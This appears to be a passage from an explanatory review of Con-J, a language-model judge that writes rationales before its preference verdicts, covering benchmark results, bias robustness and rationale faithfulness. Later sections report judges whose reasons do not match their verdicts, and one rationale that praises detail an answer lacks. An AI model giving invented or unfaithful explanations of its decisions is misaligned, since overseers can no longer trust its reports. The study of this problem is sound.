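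| Extra loss on the verdict | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.77 | 68.13 | 89.50 |
| DPO-style, without a frozen copy | 61.13 | 66.35 | 90.07 |
| Margin (the final method) | 63.06 | 73.90 | 90.96 |

The row without any extra loss is the most informative for Con-J. Training only on right judgments gave a score of 61.77 on JudgeBench, whereas Con-J barely improved on the private data when it imitated its own right judgments. The most likely reason is that a 7B model learns much more from judgments written by a model ten times its size than from its own. However, Zhang and colleagues took some training material from standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The largest part of JudgeBench comes from MMLU-Pro, which is partly a filtered version of MMLU, so familiarity with the questions may explain some of the score.

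This complicates the argument for learning only from preference labels. Con-J doesn't depend on an outside model, but its rationales are limited to what a 7B model can write in 512 tokens. Longer reasoning seems to help on JudgeBench. *JudgeBench* reports scores of 56.57 for GPT-4o and 80.86 for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, with the same prompt for both.

### Better data for scalar models

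Scalar models improved over the same period without generating written judgments. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but train on 26 million preference pairs, over 300 times as many as the 2024 models. People verified some of the labels and guided language models in filtering and correcting the rest.

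An 8B version trained on a larger pool of 40 million pairs scored 82% on JudgeBench when *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* measured it with the official averaging method. The 2024 scalar model from the same Llama had scored 62.29%. The newer model matches o3-mini at its highest setting without writing any reasoning. This gain came mostly from data, and it is much larger than whatever Con-J gained on its private data by keeping the language model's original output layer.

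RewardBench 2 succeeded RewardBench in 2025. It uses new human-written questions, usually with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%. It covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects published results, listed a top accuracy of 92.1 for an unnamed model and 86.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2. These figures are only a rough guide to the best current score.

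### Cost, and the test that is missing

The four-answer format also shows that written judgments take more computation than scalar scores. A scalar model processes each answer once and produces four scores. Con-J compares two answers at a time, so comparing every pair takes six judgments, each with up to 512 tokens generated one after another. A knockout contest would need only three judgments, but one wrong verdict could eliminate the best answer. The extra computation matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a reward model may score many thousands of answers, but hardly at all to a person who checks a few dozen comparisons and wants to read the reasons.

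Ye and colleagues never used Con-J to train a language model to give better answers, which is the main use of the scalar models it is meant to replace. They do suggest using it in repeated rounds of DPO, in which a model produces pairs of answers and a judge picks the better one. Con-J would suit this because the judge only has to pick an answer, so its written judgment doesn't need to be turned into a score.

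Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for that experiment. Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered their data further and trained new models that scored 96.8 and 95.5 on RewardBench, well above the ones they had released. They withheld these models for testing in RLHF because they could not tell whether the higher scores came from a better reward signal or from overfitting to the benchmark.

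## Is Con-J more robust to biased data, and do its rationales explain its verdicts?

To test robustness, Ye and colleagues planted misleading patterns in the Math data and measured how much each model relied on them. They selected pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so a judge could decide every pair on correctness alone. They then had GPT-4o rewrite a fraction γ of the training pairs to contain a pattern, with γ = 0.33 for a third of the pairs and γ = 1 for all of them.

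The researchers tried two patterns of bias. For the format bias, GPT-4o restated the preferred answer in simple, everyday language and the other answer in precise mathematical language, without changing the meaning or length of either. For the length bias, GPT-4o summarised the preferred answer's key points, and the researchers added the summary to the end of that answer. In the box question, the answer of 6 decimetres would gain a recap with no new information, and the answer of 5 would stay the same.

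A model can fit such pairs by checking the mathematics or by spotting the recap, and at γ = 1 both methods fit the labels equally well. Ye and colleagues therefore used two test sets, one unaltered and one with the pattern reversed, so that the *wrong* answer has the everyday wording or the recap. They compared the scalar model, Con-J, and a version of Con-J that was trained without rationales and wrote none when judging. At γ = 1 all three scored over 99% on the biased training data.

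Con-J outperformed the scalar model when both were trained on biased data. On the reversed sets, it also did significantly better than the version without rationales once γ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for length. The two versions of Con-J had similar average accuracy on the unaltered sets, so rationales seem to help only when the data contain a shortcut.

### What the averages hide

For the length bias at γ = 1, Ye and colleagues split the unaltered test set by whether the better answer was longer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

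| Version | Better answer is longer | Better answer is not longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 67.95 | 58.71 | 9.24 |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.01 | 47.14 | 35.87 |

Without rationales, the judge does worse than chance when the better answer isn't longer. Adding rationales shrinks the gap from about 36 points to 9.

A model that had learned nothing could show an equally small gap, so the gap does not show that Con-J learned to check the mathematics. Con-J's overall accuracy here must lie between 58.7 and 68.0, compared with 85.0 after training on the ordinary Math data. The untrained model scored 63.4 on the ordinary test, so Con-J may have gained almost nothing from the fully biased pairs. The untrained model's accuracy on the same two groups would help to settle this, but the breakdown covers only the two trained versions. Con-J did learn something useful when the training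 data was less biased, clearly beating the untrained model on the unaltered set for the format bias for γ up to 0.67.

Con-J might also have learned a narrower shortcut, such as looking for a recap at the end, which ordinary answers rarely have. This shortcut could explain both the 99% on the training data and the small gap on unaltered answers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers in the reversed set have recaps, and Con-J beat the version without rationales on that set too.

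### Two arguments for robustness

Ye and colleagues first argue that rationales give the model something else to learn besides the label. Write j_r for the rationale and j_y for the verdict. The log-probability of a whole judgment is then a sum:

log P(j | p) = log P(j_r | p) + log P(j_y | j_r, p).

A model that gives only verdicts has to fit the biased labels directly. The argument is that also training it to write rationales spreads the bias over the rationale and verdict terms, which weakens its effect on the verdict. The formula describes imitation, which has almost no weight in Con-J's loss, but DPO's log-ratios split in the same way.

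The same biased labels determine which rationales count as positive, which weakens the argument. A rationale that praises answer 1 for its helpful recap is positive whenever the label favours answer 1. Hint-driven sampling even prompts the model to justify the answer the label favours. In the preprint, Ye and colleagues claimed that the bias influenced the rationale term less than the verdict term. They dropped this claim from the conference version and kept only the general one about regularisation.

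The argument is stronger if the untrained model mentions calculation errors more often than everyday wording when it compares two mathematics answers, as it probably does. Many of the positive rationales would then contain the real reason for the label, and training would reinforce that reason along with the verdict. But by the same logic, rationales would protect less against a bias toward something the model already tends to praise, such as detail.

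The second argument is that Con-J stays closer to what the language model learned before preference training. Ye and colleagues represent this as a penalty on moving the parameters θ away from their starting values θ₀:

ℓ(θ) = ℓ_data(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The paper assumes that an ideal θ* always judges correctly, and that pretrained parameters are closer to it than random ones. Con-J keeps the original output layer, while the scalar model adds a value head with random parameters, so the pull towards θ₀ should be weaker for the scalar model. The penalty is only an analogy, since it appears in neither model's loss. The scalar model also starts from the same Qwen2-7B-Instruct parameters, except in its small head.

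The conclusion is better supported than this derivation. On the reversed format set at γ = 0.33, Ye and colleagues found that the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model and 49.8% of the pairs where Con-J did worse. So in about six of every seven wins, Con-J gave the same correct verdict as the untrained model. In about half of its losses, it misjudged a pair that the untrained model had judged correctly, so the biased training did some damage.

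Two other differences in training would also tend to keep Con-J closer to its starting point than the scalar model. DPO's loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, which the scalar loss doesn't do. The scalar model's peak learning rate was also 18 times Con-J's, according to the conference version. Either difference could have made the scalar model learn more of the bias, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lack of rationales or the new head caused its worse performance. The comparison between the two versions of Con-J is better controlled, because both use DPO and the original output layer.

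Retaining the untrained model's judgment helps in this experiment because that model already tends to prefer correct mathematics. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it could be an obstacle to teaching a model fundamentally different values. Con-J improved a great deal on Creation after starting close to chance, which is mildly reassuring. But learning an unfamiliar taste in headlines is probably easier than overturning a firm preference.

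### Bias outside the experiment

The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a judge can recognise the better content when the style of the answers varies. The public Con-J scored 65.6 on it in *Judging the Justification*. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.1 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model trained on the same public data. Most of the difference comes from safety questions, where the scalar model leads by 10.6 points. In chat, mathematics and code it leads by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The two models started from different language models, so this comparison doesn't refute the controlled experiment, but it provides no evidence that Con-J is less influenced by style in practice.

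Con-J's verdicts are vulnerable to the order of the answers. *Judging the Justification* swapped the two answers in pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, and found that Con-J chose the same answer in both orders only 69.9% of the time.

### Are the rationales true, and do they match the verdicts?

A rationale explains a verdict only if it is true, supports the verdict and helped produce it. Ye and colleagues measured the first two. Their correctness scale runs from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct). On their consistency scale, 3 means the rationale favours the same answer as the verdict, 2 means its preference is unclear, and 1 means it contradicts the verdict.

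Six graduate students rated judgments on 100 questions from the Math test set, with three raters per question. For each question, they rated one judgment by Con-J and one by the untrained model, in random order. Average correctness was 3.47 for Con-J and 2.95 for the untrained model, a significant difference. Average consistency was 2.87 and 2.91, respectively. The raters agreed closely.

An average of 3.47 lies between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", which is modest for school mathematics. Some of the improvement must also come from better verdicts, since a rationale for the wrong answer usually has to contain a false statement. Training raised Con-J's accuracy in Math by about 22 percentage points, which alone would account for the whole rise of 0.52 if rationales for right verdicts score 2.4 points higher on average than those for wrong ones.

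The drop in consistency is tiny, but GPT-4o's ratings show the same trend. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate six checkpoints of Con-J, trained on 2,000 to 64,000 pairs. As training went on, correctness rose and consistency fell. They suspect that because the labels supervise only the verdict, training improves the verdicts faster than the reasoning.

However, whenever GPT-4o disagreed with the students about consistency, it gave the higher score. Its correctness ratings were almost unrelated to theirs on questions where GPT-4o itself chose the wrong answer, so Ye and colleagues excluded questions on which it disagreed with the label.

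Low consistency is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong. Where GPT-4o rated consistency 1 or 2, Con-J's verdicts were only 59.9% accurate, against 85.0% overall. In one such case, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The question is how much they must build on each of the two remaining days. Answer 1 gives 700 metres because of a calculation error, while answer 2 gives the correct 475. Con-J correctly picks answer 2, but its rationale doesn't explain the choice, since it describes answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and answer 2 as also correct.

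High consistency is less informative, because a judge can argue coherently for the wrong answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed annotators the rationales of twelve other judges without the questions or answers. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference, annotators inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human preference from 2%.

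The reference labels can be wrong too. One of Ye and colleagues' examples asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Answer 1 gives 13 July and answer 2 gives 12 July. Con-J picks answer 1, and the paper marks this choice as incorrect. But going back 12 days from 12 August gives 31 July, and going back another 18 gives 13 July, so Con-J was right. GPT-4o gave its rationale only 2 out of 5 for correctness, and in the preprint Ye and colleagues describe both the rationale and the verdict as incorrect.

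The rationale in this example has a different fault. It praises answer 1 for "a detailed reasoning process", but that answer only states the date twice. Con-J's verdict was therefore correct, but its reason was partly invented. Con-J may even have preferred answer 1 for its length.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the rationales are useful to another judge. They gave the untrained model rationales written by later checkpoints, and its verdicts became more accurate. Rationales from the final checkpoint helped about as much as GPT-4o's. However, most rationales reveal the verdict of the model that wrote them, so the untrained model could improve by copying a better judge's verdict without using the reasons.

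### Rewarding the rationale

Con-J's training doesn't directly reward a better explanation of the same verdict, because in every training pair one judgment has the right verdict and the other doesn't. When Ye and colleagues trained one judge on top-rated rationales and another on lower-rated ones, the first gave more accurate verdicts, but the two wrote rationales of nearly the same quality. GPT-4o rated the correctness of their rationales at 4.25 and 4.15, and the untrained model's at about 4.15. Consistency did not improve.

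Several methods from 2026 do supervise the reasons. Wang and colleagues took human annotators' written explanations of their preferences and had GPT-5 split them into separate points. Their judge lists its own reasons, and another language model matches these to the human points one to one. The score for the matches is multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a judge with good reasons and a wrong verdict gets no reward. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its own reasoning.

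*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise rewards a judgment only if the verdict is right and the rationale captures the main points of a reference explanation. It measures "spurious correctness", the share of right verdicts whose rationales miss those points. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for a judge that first lists the differences between the answers and then decides which matter. All three papers compare their methods with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. The figures are percentages.

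| Measure | Before | Verdict-only reward | Verdict and rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, Wang and colleagues (higher is better) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Spurious correctness, Lai and colleagues, 14B judge (lower is better) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Spurious correctness, Chen and colleagues (lower is better) | 10.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |

In each case, training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, although verdict accuracy rose slightly in both experiments on spurious correctness. Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell almost to zero.

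The pattern did not hold for Lai and colleagues' smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, which showed slightly less spurious correctness on the same dataset after verdict-only training. Their measure is also limited because Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference explanations and graded the rationales, and it unsurprisingly scored best. Wang and colleagues used reasons from people, but the combined reward raised the match only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, which their training data did not cover.

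These results seem to conflict with the students' finding that Con-J's rationales became more correct, but both can be true because a rationale can be accurate without giving the reason that mattered to people. For example, "Answer 1 shows its working" may be accurate even when the annotators chose answer 1 for its result. Con-J also began as a much weaker judge, so it had more false claims to correct as its verdicts improved.

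Better reasons appear to matter when a judge is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues used several judges as reward models for the same language model. The quality of the resulting models correlated only weakly with the judges' verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.37), but strongly with the share of judgments that had both a right verdict and a matching rationale (0.95). These correlations are based on only a handful of judges, some of them trained on the same kind of rationale score.

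The method in *Judging the Justification* is the closest to Con-J, because it also trains with DPO on pairs of judgments. It treats a rationale as a "decision certificate" and needs no reference explanation. Automated checks score whether the claims are supported, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. The geometric mean of these scores is the rationale's quality Q, between 0 and 1. With O = 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the total score is

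(O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with 0 < λ < 1.

If λ is 0.5, a right verdict with a worthless rationale scores 0.67, and a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale scores 0.33. A right verdict therefore always outscores a wrong one. When every sampled verdict is right, the method pairs the best rationale with the worst if their scores differ enough. Con-J lacks these comparisons. Adding them raised the share of pairs that a judge got right in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

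### Did the rationale cause the verdict?

None of these scores shows that a judge reached its verdict because of its rationale. Con-J could favour an answer for its length, then mention only a real arithmetic error in the other answer. That rationale would still earn full marks for correctness and consistency.

Con-J writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can influence the verdict. The untrained model's verdicts did change when it was given rationales from a stronger judge. But Con-J is just as accurate on ordinary data when it writes no rationale, so it can evidently reach most of its verdicts without one. Its 59.9% accuracy in the low-consistency cases also suggests this, because it is above chance even though those rationales either didn't clearly favour one answer or favoured the one the verdict rejected.

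The bias experiment doesn't resolve this, because the version without rationales was both trained and tested without them. Training on rationales may have changed what the model learned, or writing a rationale before each verdict may have influenced that verdict. Asking the fully trained Con-J for verdicts alone on the reversed sets would help separate these explanations.

*Judging the Justification* includes a related test, in which the researchers changed an important point in one answer and checked whether the assessment of that point in the rationale also changed. For a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, their training raised the rate of such changes from 64.5% to 88.9%. This shows that the rationale depends on what the answers say, but the verdict could still depend on something else. The researchers concede that they have not shown the rationales to reflect the model's actual decision process.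 A more direct test for Con-J would be to replace its rationale with one that favours the other answer, just before it gives the verdict, and measure how often the verdict changes.
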